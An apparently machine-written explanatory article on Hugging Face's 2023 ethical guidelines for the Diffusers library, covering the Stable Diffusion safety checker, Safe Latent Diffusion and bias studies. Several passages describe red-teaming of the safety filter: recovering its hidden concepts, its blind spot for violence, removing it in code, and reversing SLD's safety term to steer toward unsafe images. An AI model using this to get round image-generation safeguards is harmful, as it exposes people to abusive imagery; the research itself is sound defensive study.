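# Hugging Face's Ethical Guidelines for the Diffusers Image-Generation Library

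## The Diffusers library and its safety checker before the guidelines, 2022

Diffusers is an open-source Python library for running and training diffusion models, the kind of AI model behind most text-to-image generators of the early 2020s. Hugging Face, a company best known for its website for sharing AI models, released the library in July 2022 and maintains it with the help of outside contributors. On 2 March 2023 the company published ethical guidelines for Diffusers, which set out six principles and listed safety measures meant to implement them. One of these measures, a filter called the safety checker that blacks out sexual images, had already been in the library for half a year. People had argued about what it blocked, why its developers hid its contents and whether anyone should be free to leave it out. Readers need to know about the engineers' earlier decisions to judge how far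 the written principles shaped later ones.

### Diffusion models on home computers

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. In training, developers add known amounts of noise to real images, and a neural network learns to predict what they added. To generate a new image, the model repeatedly subtracts some of the noise the network predicts. Boykis (2022) explains in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the denoising network takes into account as it works. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which saves a lot of computing, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels.

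A Diffusers pipeline joins the text encoder, denoiser, decoder and any safety checker so that one call produces an image. Hugging Face announced the library in its *Releases* with three goals: to gather diffusion research from scattered code into one maintained project, to reproduce systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E in a form the public could use, and to offer a simple interface for training models or reusing existing ones. Safety was not one of these goals, but the company also wanted each pipeline to stay as close as possible to the original implementation, so a faithful copy of a system with a safety filter would have one too.

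Researchers at CompVis, a German university group, developed Stable Diffusion with the company Stability AI and LAION, a non-profit that collects image datasets. At first, only academics and independent researchers could apply for access to the model. On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released it to the public. Anyone with an account could then download it from the Hub, Hugging Face's website for models, datasets and demos, after accepting the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022), which allows free use but forbids the harmful uses it lists.

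Stable Diffusion ran on modest hardware. In its notes for the early-access version, Hugging Face asked for a graphics card with at least 10 gigabytes of memory. A patch just after the public release stored the model's weights at half precision and cut the requirement to under 6,900 MiB, which an 8-gigabyte gaming card could meet. Earlier systems of comparable quality had run on their owners' servers, where the owner could refuse a prompt or close an account. Nobody had that control when Stable Diffusion ran on a home computer, so any safeguard had to be part of the software.

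### Where the checker came from

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) dates the safety checker's addition to three days before Stable Diffusion's public release. Researchers with early access worked without it. Patrick von Platen of Hugging Face prepared the change, and Patrick Esser, one of the model's creators, merged it into the original Stable Diffusion code. The original image-generation script then loaded the checker from Diffusers and saved the checked images instead of the raw ones. Suraj Patil added the module to Diffusers itself, and it went out in version 0.2.3, which Hugging Face issued for the public release.

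It is less clear who decided on the filter. In the notes to that version, Hugging Face described it as "following the model authors' guidelines and code", although some of the code had gone from Hugging Face to the model authors. A Hugging Face employee later recalled that the approach had come out of discussions with Stability AI, and the plain list of blocked concepts appeared in a LAION repository. So several organisations contributed to the filter, and they settled on it in the last days before a launch.

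The safety checker is more than six months older than the 2023 guidelines, so they cannot have been the reason it was created. In Hugging Face's July 2023 post *Happy 1st anniversary 🤗 Diffusers!*, the team described the checker together with a newer watermarking feature and wrote that its "ethical charter" guides the development of both. That may be true of the watermark, or of later work on the checker.

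### How the checker decides

In Hugging Face's 2022 source code, the *safety checker* examines the finished image and does not use the prompt. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and produces similar embeddings for an image and a text that fits it. In the checker, each embedding has 768 numbers.

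The code first computes the embedding of the image. It then compares that embedding with 17 stored vectors, each of them the CLIP embedding of a word or short phrase for something the filter should catch. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Between a picture and a text CLIP seldom gives anything close to 1, even when the two match well, so the cut-offs look low. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, set by hand, and the ones that Rando and colleagues list run from 0.18 to 0.22. For every concept the code computes

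score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

and rounds the result to three decimals. A score above zero counts as a match, and a single match is enough to block the image.

The adjustment is normally zero. Before testing an image against the 17 concepts, the code runs the same kind of test against three other vectors, which the developers labelled "special care" and which represent depictions of children. If the image matches any of these, the adjustment becomes 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01, a quarter of the range they span. A special-care match never blocks an image by itself, so an ordinary picture of a child passes unless it also comes close to one of the 17 concepts.

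For example, an image might have a similarity of 0.185 to one concept, whose threshold is 0.190, and be nowhere near the other 16. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented for illustration. Without a special-care match, the image passes because its similarity is below the threshold. But if it also has a similarity of 0.215 to a special-care vector whose threshold is 0.200, the stricter setting applies and the image fails.

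| Invented example | No special-care match | Special-care match |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the concept | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Threshold | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Adjustment | 0 | 0.010 |
| Score | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Outcome | image returned | black image |

When an image failed the check, the code set every pixel to zero, producing a black picture, and logged a warning that suggested trying another prompt or seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). The code computed a separate score for each concept but returned only a yes or no for each image, so a developer whose harmless picture came back black could not easily tell what it had supposedly resembled. The checker's developers noted in a code comment that a higher starting adjustment would make the filter stronger but also block more benign images.

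### What it missed and what it blocked by mistake

The code was public from the start, but it stored the 17 concepts only as vectors, which hid the words themselves. To recover them, Rando and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran a large vocabulary through the same CLIP text encoder and looked for vectors that matched the stored ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near matches for the other two. The LAION list, which they learned of after releasing their paper, confirmed that the search had worked.

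All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. None concerned violence, and in the group's trials the filter let through violent and gory images, including images of violence against children. The special-care setting did not help, because it only tightens a test for sexual content. The filter also made mistakes with sexual content, and users could evade it.

Boykis quotes the list of misuses that Stable Diffusion's creators published with the model. It includes demeaning portrayals of people, impersonation without consent, disinformation, "egregious violence and gore", and sexual content shown to people who had not agreed to see it. Of these, the checker tested only for sexual content, so a gap between the documented misuses and the code's checks existed well before anyone wrote guidelines for Diffusers.

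The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked the model for a harmless picture of one well-known politician in swimwear 15 times, using different seeds, and the checker blacked out 8 of the results. It blocked none when they put another politician, an actress, "a man" or "a woman" in the same scene. The likely reason is that CLIP had placed pictures of this one man close to one of the blocked concepts. A filter built on an embedding inherits the associations in the embedding's training data, which is why the group treated the result as a question of fairness as well as accuracy. The sample is small, and 8 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 79 percent. The researchers also found the case by chance and did not attempt a full evaluation, so the result shows that such errors happen but doesn't establish how often an ordinary user would meet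 one.

Others had the same problem. Boykis got a black square while trying to make a picture of dolphins. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) presents a method for steering the model away from unsafe content during generation. Its experiments required an automatic way to count inappropriate images, and the researchers rejected the built-in checker because of its "high false positive rate" and used two other classifiers. They were offering an alternative to filters of this kind, so they had some reason to think poorly of them, but a bad classifier would also have hurt their own results.

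### The argument over hidden concepts

Rando and colleagues objected more to the secrecy around the filter than to its mistakes. The checker had no model card, the short document that normally describes what a model does and where it fails. Application developers who relied on it could not have known that it ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a second filter for violent images. The group drew on an old rule of computer security, that a system should stay safe even when an opponent knows how it works. They wanted developers to document safety measures openly, keep a public record of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones. They also saw a political risk, because a hidden list of forbidden concepts could be used for censorship as easily as for safety, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

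Rando and colleagues took their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to the people who had added the model to Hugging Face's software. The developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden its concepts to spare users contact with explicit material. The researchers thought this reason was fair but didn't outweigh the drawbacks.

The developers had given a different reason elsewhere. In a paragraph for the model card, which von Platen merged, natolambert wrote in *Add safety module functionality to readme* that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". Hiding them did not make the filter hard to reverse-engineer, because the search through the vocabulary took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone can rent for less than a dollar. Sparing users explicit words is a more reasonable aim,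 but one sentence stating that the checker covers sexual content and not violence would have told application developers what they most needed to know without exposing anyone to such words. A user in natolambert's discussion thread asked for about that much, at least broad hints of what the filter detected besides nudity, and a participant passed the question on to two colleagues.

### On by default, but optional

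Until October 2022, a developer who wanted unfiltered output from the Stable Diffusion pipeline had to alter the code. That month, von Platen made the safety checker optional. The entry for version 0.5.0 in Hugging Face's *Releases* mentions only "more customizable options for safety checker". The pipeline still loaded the checker by default, but a developer could choose to load the pipeline without it. Anyone who did so got a warning to respect the model's licence and to keep unfiltered results out of services open to the public.

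The case for letting users turn off the filter rested largely on research. In a thread on the Hub, *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?*, a user pointed out that the model's accepted uses included probing its limitations and biases. The user argued that nobody can study what a model produces if a filter replaces some of the output with black squares and gives no explanation. The argument is strong, and the false positives strengthen it, because a researcher who counts only the surviving images has a sample already skewed by CLIP's associations. One person replied that removing the filter took a couple of lines of code, but was deliberately vague about which lines because the authors had clearly chosen to include a safety feature. The old arrangement had therefore offered little protection, since anyone able to edit a Python file could get round it, and it mostly held back people who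 wanted to stay within the supported software.

A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, told students about the new option the day after its release and asked them to use it only for experiments and research. It warned that using the option in production services, demos or anything else open to the public might breach the licence. Diffusers could not enforce this limit, because a library running on someone else's machine cannot detect whether it is being used for research or for a commercial website. The default protected users who left it unchanged, and the maintainers relied on a warning and the licence for everyone else.

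Some developers found the choice too crude. One complained that the change left only two possibilities, a filter that blacked out the whole picture or no filter at all, in the GitHub issue *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array*, which the software company Lightrun has republished. Many applications need something in between. Reddit, for instance, covers a sensitive picture with a notice and lets an adult click through. The developer proposed letting the checker flag an image without blacking it out, while keeping the black image as the default. This would have been safer than the new option for anyone running a public service, because a service that found black squares unacceptable could have kept the detection and decided for itself what to do with flagged images.

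The issue drew 30 comments, 12 of them from maintainers. One Hugging Face employee, apparently the account meg-huggingface, entirely agreed that the company should write and maintain such tools, including blurring. She wrote that the existing approach came from the talks with Stability AI and "it definitely wasn't one I had recommended". The more careful work was held up because Hugging Face did not have enough engineers with free time, and the job description for someone to do it was still awaiting approval. She also wanted Stability AI to agree to any change, but another participant did not see why that company should have a say over how people used the model.

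## What the guidelines of March 2023 say and what they commit the project to

While users argued about the safety checker, Hugging Face made it optional in more pipelines in version 0.12, shortly before the guidelines appeared. Pull request 2330 added the guidelines to the library's documentation as a 42-line page, with a two-line entry in the table of contents next to the guides on design philosophy and on how to contribute. It changed no code. The company announced the page on 2 March in a blog post, *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023). Both texts use "we" throughout, and neither makes a particular person responsible for the principles.

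### Two versions of one text

The six principles are word for word the same in both versions, but the paragraphs around them differ. The documentation page, *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines*, lists the risks: copyright problems for artists, deepfakes, sexual content in inappropriate contexts, impersonation without consent, and social biases that harm marginalised groups. The safety checker tested for only one of these, sexual content. The blog post mentions only "potential negative impacts on society".

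The documentation and the post also give the guidelines different purposes. According to the documentation, they should steer the library's development, its users' contributions and its "usage". In the post, the company's aim was only to guide the maintainers' technical decisions about community contributions. This narrower purpose fits the principles better, because all six describe how the project will behave and none restricts what users make. The post is also clearer about who has to act. The documentation leaves it to "the Diffusers community" to apply the guidelines, but only maintainers can accept or refuse a pull request.

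The documentation limits all six principles by stating that they "apply generally" but that the team will "primarily implement them" when a technical choice raises an ethically sensitive issue. It doesn't define which choices are sensitive, though the list of risks is a fair guide.

### The six principles

Under the transparency guideline, the team promises contributors and users that it will be open in managing pull requests, explaining its choices and making technical decisions. Outsiders can check much of this because the pull requests are public. They could, for example, take a sample of refused ones and count how many came with a reason. They can't see private discussions, such as the talks with Stability AI that had partly led to the safety checker. The promise also covers only how maintainers decide, so a maintainer who merged a harmful feature and explained why would still have kept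 the promise.

Consistency means giving users "the same level of attention" and keeping the project technically stable. An outsider could count the changes that broke existing code, or compare how long different people waited for a reply. But the team set no target, so it would be hard to judge whether the project had met this commitment.

Simplicity is a promise to users to keep the project's goals "lean and coherent". This is close to a matter of taste and has no obvious connection with the listed risks. It could even be a reason not to add a safety feature, since a filter or watermark is one more component to maintain.

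The guideline on accessibility reads more like a description than a promise. The project "helps lower the entry bar" for people without technical expertise, which makes research accessible to more of them. This claim is easy to check, and the library had a good record on it. By version 0.12, Hugging Face had added support for LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model without changing the rest of it. LoRA let people adapt Stable Diffusion on consumer graphics cards and share the result as a file of about 3 megabytes.

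In its principle on reproducibility, Hugging Face said it would "aim to be transparent" about whether the original code, models and datasets are reproducible. This is weaker than the principle's name suggests, because it doesn't promise that researchers can reproduce the models in the library. Hugging Face can meet the commitment with one sentence in the documentation, even if that sentence is an acknowledgment that the work isn't reproducible. An outsider could check which of the library's pages have such a sentence.

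Responsibility is the only principle that mentions danger. It gives the community "a collective responsibility to our users" to anticipate and mitigate the technology's risks. The words "to our users" are odd because most of the listed risks fall on other people, such as an artist whose style someone copies or a woman whose face someone puts into a pornographic picture. The principle is also the hardest to check, because an outsider can see whether a safety measure exists but not whether the team anticipated enough. And when responsibility is collective, no single person has to answer for a failure.

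Transparency, consistency, simplicity and accessibility would apply equally well to any software library, and reproducibility is an ordinary norm of research. Only one sentence in the guidelines is about preventing harm, although the preamble lists five kinds of harm. The rest is largely good management, which does have some ethical value. For example, the dispute over the filter's hidden concepts was partly a failure at "explaining our choices to users".

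### Rules for design but not for ethics

The guidelines contain no rule for refusing a contribution. They do not rank their principles, name anyone to decide disputed cases or set a date for reviewing the text. The team promised to track risks and adapt the guidelines as new harms emerge, but without a review date it is hard to show that the promise has been broken.

Hugging Face's *How to contribute to Diffusers* sets a firmer rule for code design than for ethics. The team says it "cannot merge" a new model or pipeline that strongly diverges from the library's design philosophy, and that anyone who disagrees with the philosophy should open a feedback issue to discuss changing it. On ethics, the team asks contributors to adhere to "the same principles of transparency and responsibility", which are two of the guidelines' six principles, and states no consequence for failing to do so. It also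 reserves GitHub issues for technical matters and lists ethical questions about diffusion models among the topics for the project's forum or Discord chat, though it warns that questions on Discord soon drop out of sight.

The lack of a ranking may have been deliberate. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* said that, for models people upload to the Hub, the company preferred "analyzing the tensions in play for each context". Judging case by case has advantages in a field that changes every few months, and a fixed rule about face generation from early 2023 might have become outdated. But someone has to make those judgements, and outsiders can only assess them if there is a record of earlier cases.

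### A test case: faces from a few photographs

Suppose a contributor submits a script that uses three photographs to teach Stable Diffusion a real person's face in a few minutes on a gaming graphics card. The library's official examples already included a similar script for DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model to depict a particular subject from a handful of pictures, and that script had worked with LoRA since version 0.12.

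Most of the principles do not determine whether the maintainers should accept the script. The maintainers can discuss it in public, give it the same attention as any other, check that it is one tidy file and note where its method comes from, and still be free to accept or refuse it.

Accessibility is a reason to accept it, because people could put themselves into their own illustrations, and a film-maker could work with a consenting actor, without expensive equipment or much expertise. Responsibility is a reason for caution, because the documentation lists both deepfakes and impersonation without consent as risks. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which 96 percent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women. The count covers only published deepfakes, so it misses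 private and harmless uses, but the abuse is still hard to dismiss as rare.

Some people see less conflict here. According to *Diffusers for Democratising Diffusion Models* (2023), a talk summary from the Indian Institute of Science, open models matter because researchers need them to study failures and test safety measures. This is a good reason to publish the method but a weaker reason to make it effortless to use, since a researcher can cope with a difficult installation that a casual abuser may not bother with.

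The maintainers could respond in at least four ways that are compatible with the guidelines: merge the script with a warning about consent, require a watermark, put it in the folder of research examples that contributors maintain themselves, or reject it. The contribution guide's test for the research folder is whether a method is "too experimental or not popular enough", but a script that copies faces might be very popular. The maintainers would also have to decide how much the script adds to what people can already do with DreamBooth, and how much a refusal would achieve when the contributor can publish the same file elsewhere. Nothing in the guidelines helps with either question.

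### The case for writing principles down

In *Stronger Together*, Hugging Face researchers Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) argue that an ethical charter does little by itself. They write that many AI charters are too vague to use, that very few explain how to reach their goals, and that a charter in isolation "cannot be enforced straightforwardly". They propose connecting the charter to a licence and technical documentation. The charter sets out how people ought to use a technology, the licence fixes how they may use it, and the documentation describes what it can do. The writers of each can then draw on the others. For instance, if the documentation shows that a model can produce a certain kind of harm, the licence can forbid it.

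Their main example is BigScience, a project in which more than a thousand volunteers trained a language model called BLOOM between May 2021 and July 2022. The project's charter included accessibility, which the members put into effect with a licence that let anyone share the model and a model card written for non-specialists. Because open release carried risks, they balanced accessibility against responsibility by also listing forbidden uses in the licence.

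BigScience also had a partial answer to conflicts between principles. Its members divided their values into intrinsic ones, which matter in themselves, and extrinsic ones, which are means to something else and which the project could replace. They classed responsibility as intrinsic and accessibility as extrinsic. If the Diffusers maintainers had adopted the same scheme, they would have had to put responsibility ahead of accessibility in the case of the face script. But the BigScience members valued accessibility as a means to openness, which they also counted as intrinsic, so a defender of the script could appeal to openness, and the maintainers would then face a conflict between two intrinsic values. The scheme is useful because people who apply it have to say what they want accessibility for, but they would still need another way to resolve that conflict.

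The argument doesn't fully cover Diffusers, because OpenRAIL licences apply to models and the face script is code. Someone who used the script to adapt Stable Diffusion and then shared the adapted model would have to pass on the original model's list of forbidden uses, so the licence would apply to the faces people made with the script. But a maintainer would have no grounds in the licence for refusing the script itself. The timing is also a problem, because Pistilli and colleagues consider it crucial to discuss values before development begins, and Hugging Face published the Diffusers guidelines about eight months after it released the library.

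All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which funded the research, and they call for further study of whether their framework works in practice. For now it is a reasoned proposal with illustrations. A later criticism concerns the framework's third part, documentation, for which *Stronger Together* relies heavily on model cards. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) objects that such practices favour what people can measure and push lived experience aside. This matters for impersonation, where a victim's account may reveal more about the harm than any test score.

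### What open-source developers think they can control

Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven people who developed, moderated or used an open-source program for swapping faces in videos. They chose the project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics, declaring that the software was for ethical uses only and not for changing faces without consent. That stand makes the project a good comparison with Diffusers.

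Even so, they felt they could do little about misuse. "We've got very limited control", one of them said, blaming the open-source licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose. The leaders had discussed a filter against pornographic images and a watermark, but many participants saw no point in either, because anyone could delete them from the source code. One leader feared that users would move to a copy of the project without its rules or moderators. Others thought the technology would spread whatever they did.

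The researchers doubted that the developers were so helpless. The leader who regretted his lack of control had helped to choose the licence. Another participant admitted that a built-in restriction would stop "a lot of people already", because many who want such videos have no interest in how the code works. The leaders also refused technical help to anyone making pornography and banned people who asked for it. But one leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and still used those reports to fix bugs. The study covers one small community and relies mainly on what its members said about themselves, so it is better evidence of how such developers reason than of how much misuse they prevented.

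Its most useful idea for Diffusers is to distinguish harm caused by faults in code or data from harm caused by people misusing software that works as its developers intended. Openness helps with faults, such as a filter that blocks one politician's holiday pictures, because outsiders can find them and propose fixes. It does little against a convincing deepfake, and it makes the tool easier to copy. Transparency and reproducibility, as Hugging Face defined them, are suited to finding faults, but deepfakes and impersonation are mostly misuse.

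The maintainers of Diffusers had more power than these hobbyists. They could decide which scripts the official library would include, test and document, and a contributor who had to publish elsewhere would lose that support. Refusing to maintain the face script would have been the maintainers' equivalent of refusing technical help. Yet the hobbyists committed to more in writing, because they named uses they would not support, while Hugging Face named risks without saying what it would refuse.

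### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

The best-known direct test of how such documents affect software developers had discouraging results. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

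Everyone then faced 11 short dilemmas, most drawn from questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between those who had seen the code and those who had not, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive to continue at home or stay late at the office. In both groups, 84 percent of professionals chose to stay late (41 of the 49 who had seen the code and 47 of the 56 who had not).

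The result does not rule out a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56, a gap on an evenly divided question would have to reach roughly 19 percentage points to be significant, and correcting for multiple tests raises that threshold. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to a general appeal. McNamara and colleagues note that several studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

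The experiment also tested people who read a code and then decided alone. Pull requests are discussed in public, so a written principle can work differently there: critics can quote it, and maintainers can cite it as a reason to reject a change. Its usefulness for this depends on how much it rules out, and a commitment to "anticipating and mitigating" risks rules out very little.

A smaller finding in the same experiment came from a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were more willing (p = 0.013). The researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that developers may learn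 more from a concrete case than from a principle. Under the heading "Examples of implementations", the Diffusers guidelines list tools and licences but no past decisions, so a maintainer judging the face script would have had no earlier case to compare it with.

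## The safety measures listed in 2023 and how each works

In its blog post on the guidelines, Hugging Face listed six safety measures and called the list "non-exhaustive". Only one, Safe Stable Diffusion, is code in the Diffusers library. Four are on the Hub, and the sixth, OpenRAIL, is a family of licences.

| Measure | What it is | Who must act | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion | Library code | The developer, by choosing this pipeline | Sexual, violent, hateful and other offensive images |
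| Bias explorer | Demo on the Hub | Anyone willing to look and draw conclusions | Social stereotypes |
| Staged release | Hub feature | The model's owner | Misuse by people the owner would turn away |
| "Not For All Eyes" tag | Hub feature | The repository's owner | Unwanted exposure to sexual or violent content |
| Community tab | Hub feature | Anyone who reports a problem, then the owner | Any harm that someone notices |
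| OpenRAIL | Legal terms | The licensor, by enforcing them | The uses each licence forbids |

The post's stated aim was to guide the maintainers' technical decisions, but five of the six measures are outside the code that maintainers review. None of the six deals specifically with artists' copyright, the first risk listed in the documentation.

The post and the first merged version of the documentation page both omit the safety checker, without explanation. The checker ran by default, while developers had to seek out Safe Stable Diffusion, so the checker probably affected far more images than any measure they listed.

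### How Safe Latent Diffusion steers an image

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) acts while the model is generating the image. Schramowski and three colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, developed the method, which Diffusers offers as the Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline. The library's documentation already had a page on the pipeline when the guidelines appeared, so SLD, like the safety checker, predates them.

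SLD extends the ordinary way of making an image follow a prompt. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the pipeline exaggerates the difference:

ordinary estimate = ε(z) + s_g · [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Here z is the partly denoised image, p is the prompt and ε is the network's noise estimate. The guidance scale s_g sets how strongly the prompt affects the image, and its default in the Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline is 7.5.

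SLD adds a third estimate, ε(z, S), where S is a written description of unsafe content. The pipeline uses it to compute a safety term, γ, and subtracts that term inside the brackets:

safe estimate = ε(z) + s_g · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)] + s_m · ν

The difference ε(z, S) − ε(z) is the direction in which the unsafe description would pull the image, so subtracting it pushes the image the other way. Each estimate is a large array of numbers, and the factor μ sets the strength of the push separately for each number:

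μ = min(1, s_S · |ε(z, p) − ε(z, S)|) if ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) < λ, and otherwise μ = 0

The threshold λ limits the push to places where the prompt seems to lead towards the unsafe description, and a higher λ brings in more of them. The safety scale s_S makes the push stronger, up to the cap of 1. (The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the paper's text describes a cap.)

The remaining term is momentum. The array ν starts at zero and keeps a running average of earlier safety terms, which strengthens the push wherever it has been going the same way for several steps:

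next ν = β_m · ν + (1 − β_m) · γ

β_m sets how much of the old average is kept at each step, and s_m sets the weight given to momentum. A warm-up period of δ steps delays the safety term so that the overall composition can form first. Momentum builds up during the warm-up but does not affect the image until the period ends.

This example follows a single number in the array, with invented values and no momentum. The estimate is 0.100 without a prompt, 0.140 with the prompt and 0.150 with the unsafe description. Ordinary guidance gives 0.100 + 7.5 × 0.040 = 0.400. With λ = 0.01 and s_S = 1,000, the prompt estimate minus the unsafe estimate is −0.010, which is below the threshold, and μ reaches its cap of 1. The safety term is then 0.050, and the safe estimate is 0.100 + 7.5 × (0.040 − 0.050) = 0.025. If the unsafe description had given 0.120, the difference would have been 0.020, above the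 threshold, and SLD would have kept the estimate at 0.400.

The standard description S consists of 20 terms, including "hate", "violence", "nudity", "drug use" and "cruelty". The researchers modelled it on content policies such as DALL-E's. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a developer can read and edit the description through a single property of the pipeline, and the pipeline returns the description it applied with each result. Rando and colleagues had wanted the safety checker to be similarly open, but its developers hid its concepts.

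### Four strengths and the I2P test

The researchers proposed four settings. The last column of this table gives the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged in their main test.

| Setting | Warm-up δ | Scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum s_m | β_m | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% |
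| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% |

The pipeline's default values match the medium setting. The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave the nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings produce something closer to a dress. The maximum setting can change the whole picture because it has no warm-up and its threshold is so high that the push applies almost everywhere. The researchers suggested it for sensitive uses such as applications for children.

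For the test, the researchers compiled a set of 4,703 different prompts called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They found them by searching Lexica, a public collection of prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, using 26 keywords for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They generated ten images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged it. Q16 detects offensive content in general, and NudeNet detects exposed genitalia.

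Without SLD, the rate ranged from 34 percent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 percent for shocking images. The researchers had searched for prompts likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't represent everyday use. More concerning, a standard tool for detecting toxic text flagged only 1.5 percent of the prompts, so a filter on the prompt's wording would have missed nearly all of them.

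Schramowski and his colleagues estimated that the classifiers flagged harmless pictures at roughly the same rate as they flagged images made at the maximum setting, so many of the remaining 9 percent may be false alarms. However, no person checked the full set of images, and Q16 learned its standards from the moral judgements of people in the United States.

The evidence on image quality is more mixed than the abstract's claim of "no adverse effect on overall image quality". A standard measure of how far generated images depart from real photographs worsened from 14.43 without SLD to 18.76 at the maximum setting. In a user study, about 63 percent of judgements either favoured the SLD image on quality or rated the two images equal.

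### Steering, filtering and checking

Stability AI instead filtered sexual material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. This achieved little on I2P, where the flagged share of images was 40 percent overall, compared with 39 percent for version 1.4. For sexual prompts, the share fell only from 35 to 29 percent. Version 1.4 with SLD at its maximum setting reached 9 percent overall and 6 percent for sexual prompts. Most of I2P is not about sex, so the overall figure is a harsh test of a sexual-content filter. Version 2 also has a different text encoder, which makes the two versions harder to compare.

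Filtering did better in a test of ethnic bias. Schramowski and his colleagues gave version 1.4 prompts such as "japanese body" for 50 countries and made 100 images for each. More than 75 percent of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35 percent. The strong setting of SLD cut Japan's rate to 12 percent and the average to about 9 percent, although countries that started with high rates still tended to have higher ones. Version 2 without SLD averaged 12 percent, and combining the two methods gave the lowest rate.

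The researchers nevertheless advised against removing all unsafe material from training data, because SLD can only steer away from what the model has learned. This reliance on learned content is also a weakness in open software, because anyone can reverse the sign of the safety term to steer towards the unsafe description, or put a political subject in the description and use SLD for censorship. The researchers acknowledged both dangers and urged developers to state what they suppress.

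SLD covers far more than the sexual content the safety checker looks for, and it gives the user a picture instead of a black square. It needs three noise estimates at each step instead of two, so it takes more computing. It also changes images without checking whether the result is safe, which the safety checker does, if crudely. The two work well together, and the Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline includes both. Neither would stop a convincing deepfake of a fully dressed person.

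All these results concern models from 2022. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux can produce legible text in images, including slurs, and methods that work on unsafe visual content do not prevent this.

### The bias explorer and *Stable Bias*

The Diffusion Bias Explorer is a web page on the Hub where visitors choose a profession and compare the pictures that different models made for it. It doesn't change the models, but it lets people without technical training see, for instance, how alike the chief executives in a model's pictures look.

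The explorer came out of a larger study, *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), which compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The study appeared on 20 March 2023, less than three weeks after the guidelines, and three of its four authors worked at Hugging Face.

The team had to measure diversity among people who do not exist and so have no gender or ethnicity. They generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined 17 phrases for ethnicity with four for gender, such as "woman" and "non-binary person". A vision model turned each image into an embedding, and an algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 clusters of similar images. The team then generated portraits for 146 professions and recorded which cluster each one was closest to. This showed which kinds of appearance a model favoured without directly labelling anyone's race or gender.

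One cluster, made up mostly of images from prompts about white men, contained about 40 percent of all the profession portraits. To compare the portraits with the US workforce, Luccioni and colleagues ranked the professions by the share of their US workers who are women and divided them into fifths. The table gives the share of portraits in clusters associated with the word "woman" for three of the five groups.

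| Professions | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

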